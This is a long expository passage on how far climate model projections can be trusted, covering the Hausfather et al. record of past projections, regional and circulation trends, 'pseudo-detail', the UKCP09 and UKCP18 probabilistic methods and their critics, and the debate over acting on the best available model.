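"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections with observations, using the warming that each implied for a doubling of CO₂. Doubling CO₂ adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so if the planet warms by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied response is 1.85°C. A model can score well on this measure even if its developers guessed future emissions badly. Fourteen of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations on this measure.

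The best-known projection that looks more accurate after correcting for forcing is the one James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated the later warming by about 54%. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, largely because it overestimated methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

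After the correction for forcing, five projections that had failed on temperature passed, but one that had passed, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, failed. Several models of the 1970s had projected temperatures about right because two errors offset each other. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to extra greenhouse gas at once, ignoring the heat that the deep ocean slowly absorbs, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The second premise is meant to exclude this kind of failure, which comparing temperatures alone would not have revealed.

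Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection against a forecast of no change. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the projection did no better than assuming no warming. The average was 0.69, so the typical error was about 31% of the error from assuming no warming. The average was also 0.69 after the correction for forcing, which suggests that the rise from ten to 14 partly reflects wider margins of error. One model from 1970 had a corrected score of 0.51, with an uncertainty range of −0.11 to 0.94. The correction is difficult partly because scientists do not know the actual forcing precisely, especially the cooling effect of airborne particles. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, some forcings also warm the planet more than others of the same size, so the right correction is not obvious.

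The 17 projections are not 17 independent tests either, since five come from two papers by Hansen's group. Even so, the record is impressive. When the earliest models appeared, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so a forecast of warming could easily have failed. Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models as a group had projected too much or too little warming.

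Newer models have not consistently done better. In December 2025 Hausfather compared three generations of models with observations, in an article Skeptical Science republished as *Comparing climate models with observations*. The average of the models run around 2004 closely matches the warming since 1970. The average of those run around 2011 warms about 10% too fast, and the average of those run around 2020 warms about 23% to 25% too fast. The newest models' average is too high mainly because a group of "hot models" responds very strongly to carbon dioxide. Most of the period since 1970 was already over when these models were run, yet their average still didn't match it, so tuning had clearly not forced a fit.

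*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that climate scientists excluded some hot models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables. Parker recommends treating flawed models this way.

### Trends in regions and in the circulation

Planners usually need to know about local rain, rivers and storms, where models have a much more mixed record than they do for global average temperature. Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well models reproduce observed trends when given the actual history of greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other influences. Most of these tests are hindcasts, so the models may have been tuned to past observations.

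Their summary lists ten successes, in which most models match both the direction and the size of an observed trend. These include rising global temperature and water vapour, Arctic warming and more intense extreme rain worldwide. Another seven are partial successes, where the models get the direction right but not the size. In the tropics, for example, the contrast in rainfall between wet and dry regions has grown more than in most simulations.

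Models also get some trends wrong. The difference in sea temperature across the tropical Pacific has increased, while most simulations show it shrinking. Models fail to reproduce the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic since 1951, which has affected European rainfall. They also fail to reproduce the recent rise in summer "blocking" over Greenland, in which areas of high pressure stay in place and divert the weather around them. Simulated summer warming in western and central Europe also differs from what has been observed.

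Models correctly reproduce some changes in winds, including the weakening of the northern summer jet stream. They also reproduce the southern jet's shift towards the pole as the ozone layer thinned, and the pause in that shift as the layer began to recover. Their success with global temperature is flawed, because they tend to achieve it with more warming in the tropical Pacific than has occurred.

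A mismatch does not prove that a model's structure is wrong. Simpson and colleagues say the fault may lie in the observations, the history of emissions supplied to the model or the method of comparison. Natural variability can also push the real climate away from its long-term course for decades. Earlier studies found that cold extremes in northern winters were increasing, contrary to the models. The disagreement disappeared when researchers allowed for changes in where the measurements were taken.

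New data do not always bring models and observations closer together. Antarctic sea ice grew for 35 years, which most models had not predicted, and then fell to record lows over the next decade. Some researchers argued that the fall brought the models back into line with observations. Roach and Polvani (2026) examined many simulations and reached a different conclusion.

The contrast between global and regional results may come from how models treat small-scale processes. Shaw and Stevens (2025), in *The other climate crisis*, attribute the successes to applying physical laws on the assumption that large and small scales are well separated. If that holds, a model can get the large-scale climate right with only a rough treatment of small storms and clouds. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, large changes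 in the tropical circulation grow out of small-scale instabilities, and current models lack the mechanisms that connect the two. The institute adds that the discrepancies may or may not persist.

### Pseudo-detail

A climate model may give a figure for every grid cell, including those with a planner's river. Eric Winsberg, a critic of the hawkmoth argument, thinks users are often wrong to trust such figures. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard (2025), in *Climate Models for Guiding Action*, use the term "pseudo-detail" for small-scale features that modellers distort so that the model works at a larger scale.

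One example predates climate modelling. In the 1940s, John von Neumann's team at the Manhattan Project tried to simulate shock waves on a grid too coarse to show the thin wave front. The calculation produced false oscillations around the front. The team suppressed them by making the simulated fluid far more viscous than any real fluid. This made the overall results reliable, but the simulation could not be used to infer the real fluid's viscosity.

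Climate modellers use similar devices. They adjust the cloud parameters until the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere balances correctly. One cloud scheme includes a made-up process that breaks up particles, because otherwise the average particle grows too large. Some models put wetlands along coasts that have none, to help join the model's land and ocean parts. These devices may be harmless for estimating global warming.

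Leaving out a physical process can harm a model's local projections, as happened with the Great Lakes of North America. The lakes affect nearby rain and snow through their surface temperature and ice cover, which depend on how water moves at different depths. Winsberg and colleagues cite work by Laura Briley and others, who found that only a third of the models in CMIP5, a set from around 2011, represented the processes needed to simulate lake temperature and ice reliably. Others treated the lakes as a column of water with no currents, or even as pieces of ocean. Such models cannot project how the lakes will affect rainfall in Michigan, even if a map of their output shows the lakes in the right place.

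The Upper Colorado River Basin is a more deceptive case, which Winsberg and colleagues take from a study by Flavio Lehner and others. One French model had large errors in how runoff, the water that reaches the rivers, responds to rain and to temperature. These errors offset each other, so the model's results for changes in runoff agreed with those of most other models and seemed good.

This matters for projections. Suppose, for example, that runoff actually rises by 2% for each 1% increase in rain and falls by 5% for each degree of warming, but a faulty model uses 4% and 15%.

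| Change in climate | True change in runoff | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% more rain, 1°C warmer | +5% | +5% |
| 5% more rain, 3°C warmer | −5% | −25% |

The faulty model is exactly right in the first row, so a test on that period would not reveal the fault. Once temperature rises without a matching increase in rain, the errors no longer cancel. Testing the responses to rain and temperature separately would have revealed the problem, which is essentially how Lehner's group found it in the French model.

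Users often can't judge whether a model is adequate for their purpose, because they download the output without knowing what the modellers distorted or why. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, finds a related difficulty in research on microbes, where the people who generate data are separate from those who use it. Adequacy is much harder to judge when the person who knows the purpose does not know how the model or dataset was made.

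### Which projections have earned trust

Climate models have their best record in projecting global average temperature, over periods of roughly 15 to 40 years. None of the forecasts that Hausfather and colleagues tested ran for longer than 40 years, but a projection made now for 2100 has to hold for more than 70, probably with much stronger forcing. The case for trusting such a projection rests on the physics as well as the record.

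A shorter lead time does not always make a projection safer to use. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main count because ten years of data were too few to distinguish a good projection from a poor one. Over the past 15 years the planet has warmed at about 0.4°C per decade, faster than in most runs of the older models. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably caused part of this, so it is too early to say whether those models are wrong about the long-term trend.

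The record also supports trusting model projections of some large-scale patterns, such as the extra warming of the Arctic and of land compared with the sea. For several others, including the growing contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics, it supports the projected direction of change but not the size. It does not support even the direction for winter winds over the North Atlantic, rainfall around the Great Lakes or runoff in the Upper Colorado. A planner would need evidence about the particular model and region before relying on such projections.

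Decisions about the Thames Barrier also depend on quantities with much weaker forecasting records than global temperature. Winter storms drive North Sea surges, and their paths are closely tied to the North Atlantic jet stream. The models missed the jet stream's recent strengthening. The collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs has no comparable forecasting record.

When a model cannot support a prediction, Katzav proposes asking only whether its results are "real possibilities", roughly, outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker thinks this fits her own view, because revealing possibilities is another purpose for which a model may be adequate, and an easier one to achieve. A planner could use an unreliable storm model to identify dangers worth preparing for without assigning them probabilities. The model still needs some evaluation, however. If a river runs dry only in a model whose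 runoff responds to warming in a physically unrealistic way, that result gives little reason to take the possibility seriously.

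## How climate model runs are turned into local probabilities

A list of possible dangers is of limited help to an engineer deciding how large a drain or how high a wall should be. In 2009 the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, tried to supply probabilities as well. Its UKCP09 projections divide the country into squares 25 kilometres across and give probabilities for changes in temperature, rainfall and other quantities in each square, up to the end of the century. The official scenarios of 2002 gave a single projection for each emissions path.

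Murphy, Sexton and colleagues (2009) explain the method and the main results in the *UK Climate Projections science report*. Their central estimate for parts of southern England is that, on the medium emissions path, summers in the 2080s will be 4.2°C warmer than in 1961–1990. They give a 10% probability to a rise of less than 2.2°C and another 10% to a rise of more than 6.8°C. They warn that each probability expresses how strongly the available evidence supports an outcome relative to the others, unlike the probabilities in a game of dice, and that new evidence would change it.

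Such figures are easy to misread. UKCP09's central estimate for summer rain in central London is a fall of between 20% and 30%. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013), in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, took this to mean a 50% chance of a fall within that range. In their longer 2015 assessment, Frigg and colleagues read it as the median, with half the probability on each side.

### Filling the gaps between 280 runs

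The Met Office team started from its global model HadCM3, which divides the atmosphere into cells about 300 kilometres across. The part that covers the atmosphere and land has at least 100 parameters. The team asked specialists which ones mattered most and what values were plausible. They chose 31 and gave a lowest, middle and highest value for each.

Trying every combination of just these three values would take $3^{31}$ runs, or more than 600 trillion. The team could do only 280 runs, and only with a simpler model called HadSM3, which replaces the ocean with a layer of water 50 metres deep that has no currents. For each version of HadSM3, they simulated the recent climate and then the climate that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. A set of runs like this, from one model with different parameter values, is called a perturbed-parameter ensemble.

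To estimate the model's results for all the other combinations of parameter values, the team built an emulator, a statistical formula fitted to the 280 runs. Given any set of values for the 31 parameters, it returns a best estimate of the model's result, with a margin of error. For example, if summer rain over Wales fell by 10% when one parameter was low and by 20% when it was high, the emulator would estimate a fall between the two for a middle value. It also allows for parameters that alter each other's effects.

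The team next weighted each combination. Before looking at observations, they treated all values in the middle 75% of each expert range as equally likely, with the probability falling linearly to zero at the two ends. They then gave more weight to combinations that reproduced the past climate well. To judge this, they reduced world maps of temperature, rain, cloud and other quantities to six patterns, and added four measures of how temperatures changed during the twentieth century.

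Let $\alpha$ stand for the 31 parameter values, $o$ for the past observations and $y_f$ for a possible future climate. The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

$$p(y_f\mid o)\;\propto\int p(y_f\mid o,\alpha)\;p(o\mid\alpha)\;p(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The first term is the probability of the future climate given a combination and the observations. The second, $p(o\mid\alpha)$, is how probable the observations would be if that combination were correct, and $p(\alpha)$ is the combination's weight under the experts' ranges. The integral adds up the results over all combinations, and $\propto$ means the total still has to be scaled to 1.

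### The discrepancy term

So far the method covers only parameter uncertainty. To allow for structural model error, the team assumed that some set of parameter values, $a^*$, gives the best simulation HadSM3 can produce, and that this simulation still differs from the real climate $y$ by an amount $\varepsilon$:

$$y=\Phi(a^*)+\varepsilon$$

The true climate equals the output of the best model version plus a discrepancy, $\varepsilon$. Nobody knows the size of the discrepancy, so the team represented it with a probability distribution, which they assumed to be a bell curve. The distribution covers both past and future climate. The past part keeps variables that the model simulates badly from having too much influence on the weights, and the future part shifts and widens the projection.

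Because nobody can compare HadSM3 with the climate of the 2080s, the team used a multi-model ensemble, a collection of 12 other climate models with different structures, as a substitute for the real world. They treated each model's output in turn as the real climate and searched for the parameter values that made HadSM3 best match it across the globe, both for the recent climate and after a doubling of carbon dioxide. The remaining difference in, say, March temperature over Wales counted as an estimate of structural error. They ran the search from four starting points for each model, which gave 48 estimates. The average and spread of these estimates set the bell curve.

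Murphy and colleagues thought the correction to the March temperature projection for Scotland was in the right direction, but they were concerned about its size. HadSM3 makes Scotland too cold in March, so it has too much snow there. When the simulated climate warms, the extra snow melts and the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which exaggerates the warming. The other models had less of this effect, so the discrepancy term lowered the projection. The weighting had also lowered it, and the resulting projection gave a probability of about 15% to a warming smaller than any model run had produced. Murphy and colleagues note that this was an extreme case, and that the correction was less than half a degree in most of the 60 monthly temperature projections they checked.

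They also declined to publish probabilities for the heat that evaporation carries away from the ground. Two of the 12 models often gave values at or beyond the edge of the range HadSM3 had produced, so the answer depended heavily on the choice of model. They left out snowfall, wind speed and soil moisture for more technical reasons.

### From 300 kilometres to 25

The calculation so far describes a climate that has settled after a doubling of carbon dioxide, in cells 300 kilometres wide. Planners need projections for a particular decade and place. The team ran 17 versions of the full HadCM3, which has a moving ocean, from 1860 to 2100, and used them to work out how HadSM3's settled response translates into change over time. Smaller ensembles covered uncertainty about the ocean, sulphur pollution and the carbon that plants and soils take up.

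For local detail, the team used a regional model with 25-kilometre cells, which takes the conditions at its edges from the global model. They again ran 17 versions, but discarded six because they had too many dry days and too little variation in the weather. From the other 11, they estimated how a change in a large cell relates to the change in each 25-kilometre cell. They ended up with 10,000 equally likely outcomes for each place.

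This last step adds detail, such as the effect of hills and coasts, but cannot correct an error in the global model. The 2010 edition of the *UK Climate Projections science report* cautions that finer detail does not mean higher accuracy. A review of UKCP09 by Hoskins, which Frigg and colleagues quote, gives the example of blocking over Europe. If the global model produces too few of these stationary areas of high pressure, so will the regional model. All 11 regional runs also came from one family of models, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they made no allowance for structural error at this stage.

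### Whether 12 models can stand in for the real world

Frigg and colleagues object most strongly to using other models as substitutes for reality. All 12 of these models ran on computers with similar limits, so they made mountain ranges such as the Andes too low and too smooth. They were also not all developed separately, since the list includes two versions of one Japanese model and a second model from the Met Office itself.

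An error shared by all the models can make the discrepancy term far too small. Suppose HadSM3 projects 3°C of warming for a region and the other models average 3.2°C, but they all omit a process that will bring the actual warming to 5°C. Comparing the models would suggest a discrepancy of about 0.2°C when the true one is 2°C. Frigg and colleagues therefore worry more that the published distribution is in the wrong place than that it is too narrow. They compare the method to using other Newtonian models to correct a slightly wrong Newtonian prediction of Mercury's orbit.

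The projection team had already made part of this criticism. Murphy and colleagues call their estimate of structural error a "likely lower bound" because some errors are common to all models. They add that it could be too large, since they treated all 12 models as equally credible and a poor model would inflate the estimate. Frigg and colleagues reply that a lower bound is not enough for a quantitative decision. A planner who knows only that the uncertainty is at least this large cannot work out how likely the climate is to go beyond the published range.

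The method also assumes that HadSM3 is close enough to the real climate for a correction of this kind to work. Frigg and colleagues dispute this, citing a 2004 study by James Murphy and others that compared 53 versions of HadSM3 with observations of 32 climate variables. The study expressed each error as a multiple of the observations' standard deviation, a measure of how much the observed values vary. Averaged over the 32 variables, the versions had errors of 5 to 8 standard deviations. For some variables the error was only one or two, but for others it was more than 23. If errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, an error of 5 or more standard deviations would occur less than once in a million cases.

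An error of many standard deviations could still be small for a planner. If the temperature of a stretch of ocean has a standard deviation of only 0.1°C, a model that makes it 0.8°C too warm is off by 8 standard deviations. UKCP09 also projects changes, and adds them to the observed climate where users want actual temperatures, so an error that stays constant cancels out. Errors don't always stay constant, though. In the Scottish snow example, a model that was too cold in the present also got the future change wrong.

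To check their estimate of past error, Murphy and colleagues found the parameter values that best reproduced the observed climate. They then compared the remaining squared errors with those they had expected, allowing for structural error and for errors in the emulator and the observations. The actual squared errors were on average about 0.3 times the expected ones, so the team seems to have overestimated structural error for the past climate, despite the faults the models share. The measured errors are a little too low because the team chose the best fit and measured its error on the same observations, although they had also used best fits when comparing HadSM3 with the other models. They note that an overestimate for the past does not guarantee one for the future.

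### Why equal weights are not neutral

The team had little reason to prefer one value in the middle of an expert range to another, so they treated these values as equally likely. Frigg and colleagues use a coin to show what is wrong with this. Suppose you know only that a coin is between 1 and 5 centimetres across. If all diameters are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it is less than 3 centimetres across. But you have just as much reason to assume that all areas of the coin's face are equally likely. Because area grows with the square of the diameter, that assumption lowers the chance to 33%.

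Climate parameters have the same problem. A modeller can use either the speed at which ice falls out of clouds or the time the ice stays in the cloud, which is inversely proportional to the speed. If the speed may be anything from half to twice its standard value, giving every speed in that range equal weight makes the chance that it is below standard one in three, while giving every corresponding time equal weight makes it two in three.

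The effect of the initial weights on the projections has to be tested, because the observations may override those weights. The team tried equal probabilities across the whole of each expert range, and then across ranges 15% wider. The final projections changed only modestly. Frigg and colleagues answer that both alternatives are close to the original choice, and that neither resembles the distribution produced by switching from speed to time. Testing a distribution of that kind would have been worthwhile, since the emulator can re-weight the combinations with little computation. Without that test, the coin example shows that the weights are partly arbitrary, but not that a different choice would have changed a planner's decision.

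### Starting conditions

The model's results also depend on the weather it starts from, which makes them harder to emulate. Frigg and colleagues consider three ways to deal with this and reject them all. If the modeller fixes the starting conditions, the emulator leaves out their effect. If she varies them, each set of parameter values gives many results, so there is no single result to emulate. If she adds them to the emulator's inputs, it has tens of thousands of inputs but only about 300 runs to fit them with.

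The second option looks more workable than they allow, because an emulator that only estimates the model's result can treat the effect of the starting weather as noise around an average. They assume that an emulator has to return the model's exact result for every combination the team has run, but Murphy and colleagues describe one that gives a best estimate with an error at least as large as the climate's natural variability.

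Natural variability still matters to anyone using the results. The team ran HadCM3 three times with the same emissions and different starting conditions. Averaged over 30 years, two runs still gave precipitation increases of about 30% over Birmingham, while the third gave just over 10%. Murphy and colleagues say their distributions include this variability, but Frigg and colleagues could not find a clear account of how.

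### Seven conditions for trust

Frigg and colleagues conclude that planners should not rely on UKCP09's probabilities for quantitative decisions. They list seven things that the producers of such projections would have to show:

1. The discrepancy term is informative about the real climate, which requires that the models share no known shortcoming and that their spread captures the uncertainty about the future.
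2. The assumed shape of the discrepancy, here a bell curve, can describe the structural errors in the sample.
3. The results hold up under reasonable changes to the initial weights, and are relevant to the risk the user has to manage.
4. The emulator has a well-defined task and works on cases outside the runs used to build it.
5. The projections include every known source of uncertainty.
6. Each step from a quantity in the model to one in the world allows for known faults, and users learn what follows from the faults it misses.
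7. There is evidence for how far ahead users have strong reason to trust the projections, and for when that trust should end.

They regard each condition as necessary, but do not claim that all seven together are sufficient. Taken literally, the first condition rules out every existing collection of climate models, because they all share known limits of resolution. It would then be no more useful for separating good projections from bad ones than the demand for complete verification, which Oreskes and colleagues showed to be impossible to meet. The condition would be more useful if it ruled out only shared faults that matter to the quantity in question. Blocking matters a great deal to summer drought in England, for example, while the height of the Andes probably matters less. The seventh condition is more practical. UKCP09 publishes the same kind of distribution for the 2020s as for the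 2080s, so users can't tell from the format that the 2080s distribution deserves less trust.

Murphy and colleagues argue that planners already use uncertain forecasts of population, technology and the economy, and that the climate probabilities are likely to be at least as robust. Since nobody can score the projections the way weather forecasts are scored, they want users to judge them by whether the design captures the main known causes of uncertainty and whether the results survive reasonable changes in the assumptions. They also admit that they left out methane released by a warming climate, and that later projections may differ, particularly at the 10% and 90% levels. They cut off the distribution below 1% and above 99%, where they did not consider the sampled data robust, but planners need those extremes if they want to know the worst plausible change.

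A reviewer of Frigg and colleagues' 2015 paper suggested that the UKCP09 team, having given so many caveats, could not have meant people to base decisions on its probabilities. Frigg and colleagues note that Wendy Parker discussed such alternative readings of UKCP09 in 2014. They reject this defence because the project published worked examples that applied the probabilities to overheating in buildings, forestry and flood policy. Their objection is fair, because the team cannot offer probabilities as an input to the design of flood defences and also treat them as facts only about a set of models. Frigg and colleagues also deny that UKCP09 would be good enough just because it was the best available tool.

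### What changed in UKCP18

The Met Office replaced UKCP09 with UKCP18 in 2018, but the new probabilities use much the same method. *UKCP18 Land Projections* (Murphy, Harris and colleagues, 2018) reports that they draw on about 350 simulations and that variants of HadCM3 still form the core. The method now estimates structural error from a newer generation of international models, which include the carbon cycle. The probabilities cover five emissions paths instead of three and, according to the Met Office's *Probabilistic Projections*, also include year-to-year variation. They still omit carbon that thawing permafrost might release.

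The larger change was that UKCP18 published individual model runs alongside the probabilities. It has 28 global projections with cells of about 60 kilometres, 15 from variants of a new Met Office model and 13 from other models. Twelve of the Met Office variants also have projections at 12 kilometres, which the Met Office used to produce a further set at 2.2 kilometres, fine enough to represent large storm clouds directly. These runs have no probabilities attached, but they let a user follow a single consistent sequence of weather across the country, which matters for a railway or an electricity network.

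The global runs also show how much model structure can matter. The Met Office's *UKCP18 Guidance* (2018) reports that variants of the Met Office model and the other models form fairly distinct clusters after about 2050. The Met Office variants supply most of the warmest futures for the UK, and the largest declines in precipitation over England and Wales. A planner who varied only the parameters of the Met Office model would have missed much of the cooler cluster. Changes in winter precipitation do not split into these clusters. Some of the global runs fall outside the range of the probabilistic projections.

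In 2022 the Met Office reissued the probabilities after finding errors in the 2018 version. One error had made the figures for maximum, minimum and average daily temperature inconsistent with each other. Another, in the software that converts results from large cells to local squares, had affected every variable. Neither came from the structure of the climate models, so a user of the original figures could not have discovered them by studying climate physics.

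The advice to users became more cautious in 2018. The UKCP18 guidance says that the probabilities depend on subjective choices, and that other researchers could reach different results with different choices. It warns against taking the use of probabilities as a sign of high confidence, and calls them "broad guidance" and a starting point for assessing risk. The real climate may also fall outside the whole range of UKCP18 results. With these caveats, the Met Office concedes much of what Frigg and colleagues had argued, but it still recommends the probabilities as the main source for anyone who needs estimates of uncertainty.

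According to the guidance, users whose decisions depend on a specific probability should test how sensitive their results are. In the earlier example of two sea barriers, the better choice changed when the probability of overtopping passed 10%. A planner facing that decision would have to check whether other defensible choices of models and weights move the probability across that threshold. UKCP18 gives only one distribution for each place, period and emissions path, so she would have to get alternative estimates from the individual runs or from models outside the project.

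## Arguments for and against acting on the best available model

A planner with a deadline may use the UKCP18 probabilities because nothing better exists. The usual defence is that imperfect information is better than none, but that depends on how wrong the model is and what the planner would have done without it.

### The case for using the model

A planner cannot avoid acting on some view of the future sea. If she leaves a river wall at its present height, she is acting as though that height will be enough. Epstein (2008) makes the general version of this argument in *Why Model?*, a lecture about models of societies and epidemics. When people ask whether he can validate his model, he asks whether they can validate theirs, because anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency.

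A written model is better than a hunch because other people can rerun it and change its assumptions to see which ones matter. They can also find its mistakes, as the Met Office did with its 2018 probabilities. In flood planning the alternative is often worse than a hunch, because an engineer who relies only on old tide records assumes that the sea will behave as it did in the past. That assumption is false, and a climate model at least includes the warming.

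A more careful defence of acting on the best available model doesn't require anyone to believe it. *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* (2014) treats a probability as a person's uncertainty, measured by the bets that person would accept. An expert can study the model, its known faults and the other evidence, and then give planners her own probability. The paper objects to scientists who present such judgements as "assumptions". Scientists may assume that the ocean behaves like a simpler one that is easier to analyse, but they can't just assume that the highest water level in the Thames Estuary in 2100 follows a bell curve, because that is a judgement about the real estuary.

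These are good reasons for the planner to consult the model, but not yet to adopt its probabilities. Epstein lists sixteen purposes of modelling other than prediction, and points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't let us predict when or where the next one will strike.

### Better than the rest or good enough

Leonard Smith, a statistician and one of UKCP09's critics, collected the standard defences of using the best available model in a talk to British insurers. His list, in *The Modeler's Mantra* (Smith 2009), includes "This is better than nothing" and "Refusing to use a model is still using a model". Smith urges students to pause if they hear themselves say any of these. In the abstract of another talk, *When Might a Climate Model Prove Fit-for-Purpose?*, he calls the claim that numbers from the best available model always have value "difficult to justify if not irrational".

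The main objection is that "best" only ranks the models, and the best one may still not be skilful enough for a planner's decision. Frigg and colleagues make this point about the research behind UKCP09, which cited evidence that the average of many models represents today's climate more skilfully than any single model does. They conclude that a model that isn't skilful enough for the decision isn't really the best available tool. In that case, a less detailed statement that deserves trust, such as that land will warm faster than the ocean, would serve the planner better.

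Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, dispute the argument that expert judgement justifies acting on the best available model. An expert may state a probability, know that it is poorly supported, and rationally refuse to bet on it. She can use Bayes' theorem to revise the probability, but not to judge whether it is good enough to act on. Smith and Stern's example is the early passenger jets that broke up because engineers did not understand metal fatigue well enough. No collection of models from that time would have given useful probabilities for when the aircraft would fail.

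A defender can rightly reply that the planner, unlike the expert, can't refuse the bet. But she can make it without accepting any model's exact figure. In the earlier example of two sea barriers, choosing the high one only means acting as if the probability of overtopping is above 10%. She could reach that view from tide records, basic physics and the size of the possible loss.

In the nineteenth century, critics attacked Robert FitzRoy for issuing storm warnings to British ships. Smith defends him, partly because sailors received warnings repeatedly and could learn how to use them. Decision-makers cannot get this kind of practice with projections for 2100, as they can with weather forecasts.

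### When free information makes a choice worse

The statistician I. J. Good gave a mathematical argument for using any free information. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), he proved that using it cannot lower the expected value of a decision, provided that the decision-maker's probabilities are right.

Suppose a planner can build a barrier that costs 10 and would certainly prevent a flood that costs 100. The chance of a flood is 0.2, so her expected loss without the barrier is 20, and she should build. Then someone offers her a free study that will correctly show whether the chance is 0.35 or 0.05, which are equally likely. If it is 0.35, she builds and pays 10. If it is 0.05, she doesn't build, and her expected loss is 5. With the study, she loses 7.5 on average instead of 10.

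The study can't make her worse off because she could always ignore it and build anyway. In general, if $s$ is what the study reports and $a$ is an option,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a EV(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,EV(a\mid s)$$

On the left she chooses after reading the report, and on the right she makes the same choice whatever the report contains. The left side is never smaller, but both sides use the correct probabilities.

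Suppose the true chance is still 0.2, but a model's estimate is 0.05. The model's user expects to lose 5 without the barrier, which is less than its price of 10, so she doesn't build it. Her true expected loss is 20. A neighbour who knows nothing about models and builds out of caution loses only 10. The free model therefore costs its user an expected 10, though she believes it saves her 5.

The model does harm here because its error crosses 0.1, the threshold at which the decision changes. An estimate of 0.6 would have been even further from the truth, but she would have built the barrier and the error would have done no harm. A wrong model can also help. If her own hunch had been 0.02, a model estimate of 0.12 would have led her to build. The "best available" defence is therefore sometimes correct, but only where there is reason to think the model's estimate is more likely than the planner's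 unaided judgement to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

A Bayesian would say that the user should have treated the model's figure as evidence and adjusted her earlier opinion, rather than adopting the figure as her own probability. To make that adjustment, she needs to know how often such models give a figure of 0.05 when the true probability is 0.2, and there is no such record for late-century projections.

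Smith's remedy is to ask scientists for one more number, the probability of a "big surprise". This is an event that matters greatly to the user and that the model could not have foreseen because of its structure. Call this probability $b$, and suppose that the model's 0.05 is right if there is no surprise. If there is one, the chance of a flood could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall chance $p$ lies in the range

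$$0.05(1-b)\;\le\;p\;\le\;0.05(1-b)+b$$

If $b$ is 5%, the chance of a flood is at most 0.0975, and the planner can safely decide not to build the barrier. If $b$ is 20%, the chance of a flood is between 0.04 and 0.24, so the model no longer settles whether to build it. Smith similarly argues that the published probabilities may be useful as they stand if scientists think a relevant surprise is unlikely enough, but are otherwise of little use for quantitative decisions. He adds that climate scientists in 2009 could often say that the chance of such a surprise was not small.

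The weakness of this remedy is that $b$ is also a judgement, and it may be as poorly supported as the figure it qualifies. Exaggerating the uncertainty also has drawbacks. Smith warns insurers that overly wide distributions can make some things appear uninsurable or lead engineers to build more than they need.

False precision is most dangerous when someone uses it to choose a single best design. *Escape from model-land* (2019) argues in its abstract that decisions are more robust when they rest on estimates of real-world quantities, with the uncertainty stated openly, than when they rest on quantities that are optimal only within an imperfect model. For example, a sea barrier built only high enough for the sea level a model projects has no safety margin if the sea rises further.

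### Projections in development planning

International aid donors often make funding conditional on the use of climate projections. Nissan, Goddard and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the use and misuse of climate change projections in international development* that such projections can guide emissions policy and broad adaptation plans, but that using them for local, practical measures is unwarranted. They object to claims that are more precise about place, date and probability than the models can support.

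One example is heat waves in Bangladesh, which dry soil helps to cause. A comparison of five widely used climate models with a reconstruction of past soil moisture found that three had the annual average wrong by more than 50%, and one by more than 250%. All five also put the seasonal cycle too late. Correcting the average would not fix the timing, so the models would need much more work before anyone could use them to project how the heat-wave season will shift.

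Projections for specific dates can mislead even if the long-term trend is right. Climate models project more rain in East Africa between March and May, but rainfall in those months has declined over recent decades. Nissan and colleagues attribute 5% of the variation in this rainfall to the long-term trend, 17% to cycles lasting a decade or more, and 78% to differences from year to year. A farming programme that prepared for wetter conditions in the 2030s could therefore face a run of dry years even if the projected trend is right.

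Long-range projections also take money and attention from other work. Very few decisions in agriculture involve planning more than about 30 years ahead, and many concern the next few days or months. Nissan and colleagues think that poor countries would often gain more from using past observations and short-term forecasts to cope better with today's droughts and floods.

They blame donors and research funders as well as scientists. Donors ask for detailed projections, and research funders reward scientists for supplying them, usually without paying for the analysis that would make them reliable. A scientist who declines knows that somebody else will supply them. Smith's list includes a version of this excuse, that the information is "better supplied by us than some cowboy". None of them faces much accountability, since the outcome is decades away.

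This is good evidence that projections are misused, but weaker evidence that the misuse does harm. The harm Nissan and colleagues can show most clearly is wasted effort, and they describe the harm from relying on overconfident projections as hidden for now. They also report that people rarely use long-term projections directly in operational decisions, and more often use them to argue for action, set priorities, write reports and satisfy funders.

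Planners can use climate scenarios without trusting any one set of probabilities. An article from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society's *The Use and Misuse of Climate Change Projections in Development* describes how Australian water managers facing long droughts around 2000 had to decide whether to add supplies and restrict demand. They had no robust way to tell whether the droughts were part of a lasting change. Analysts compared the options under several plausible climates, then repeated the comparison with different weights on each climate.

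### Who is responsible when a model is put to a new use

The people who build a climate model seldom choose all the purposes it serves. Winsberg and colleagues discuss "representational risk", the risk that a modeller's decision about what to include or how to represent it is inadequate for a purpose and later leads to harm, such as a false conclusion or a loss of public trust. For instance, representing the Great Lakes crudely may be harmless until someone uses the model to project rain in Michigan.

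On this account, choosing a ready-made model is a decision about how to represent the world, so users cannot pass all the blame to the developers. Developers have a duty to state as clearly as they can what the model is and is not adequate for. Users, and the funders or companies that promote new uses, are responsible for preventing harms they can reasonably foresee.

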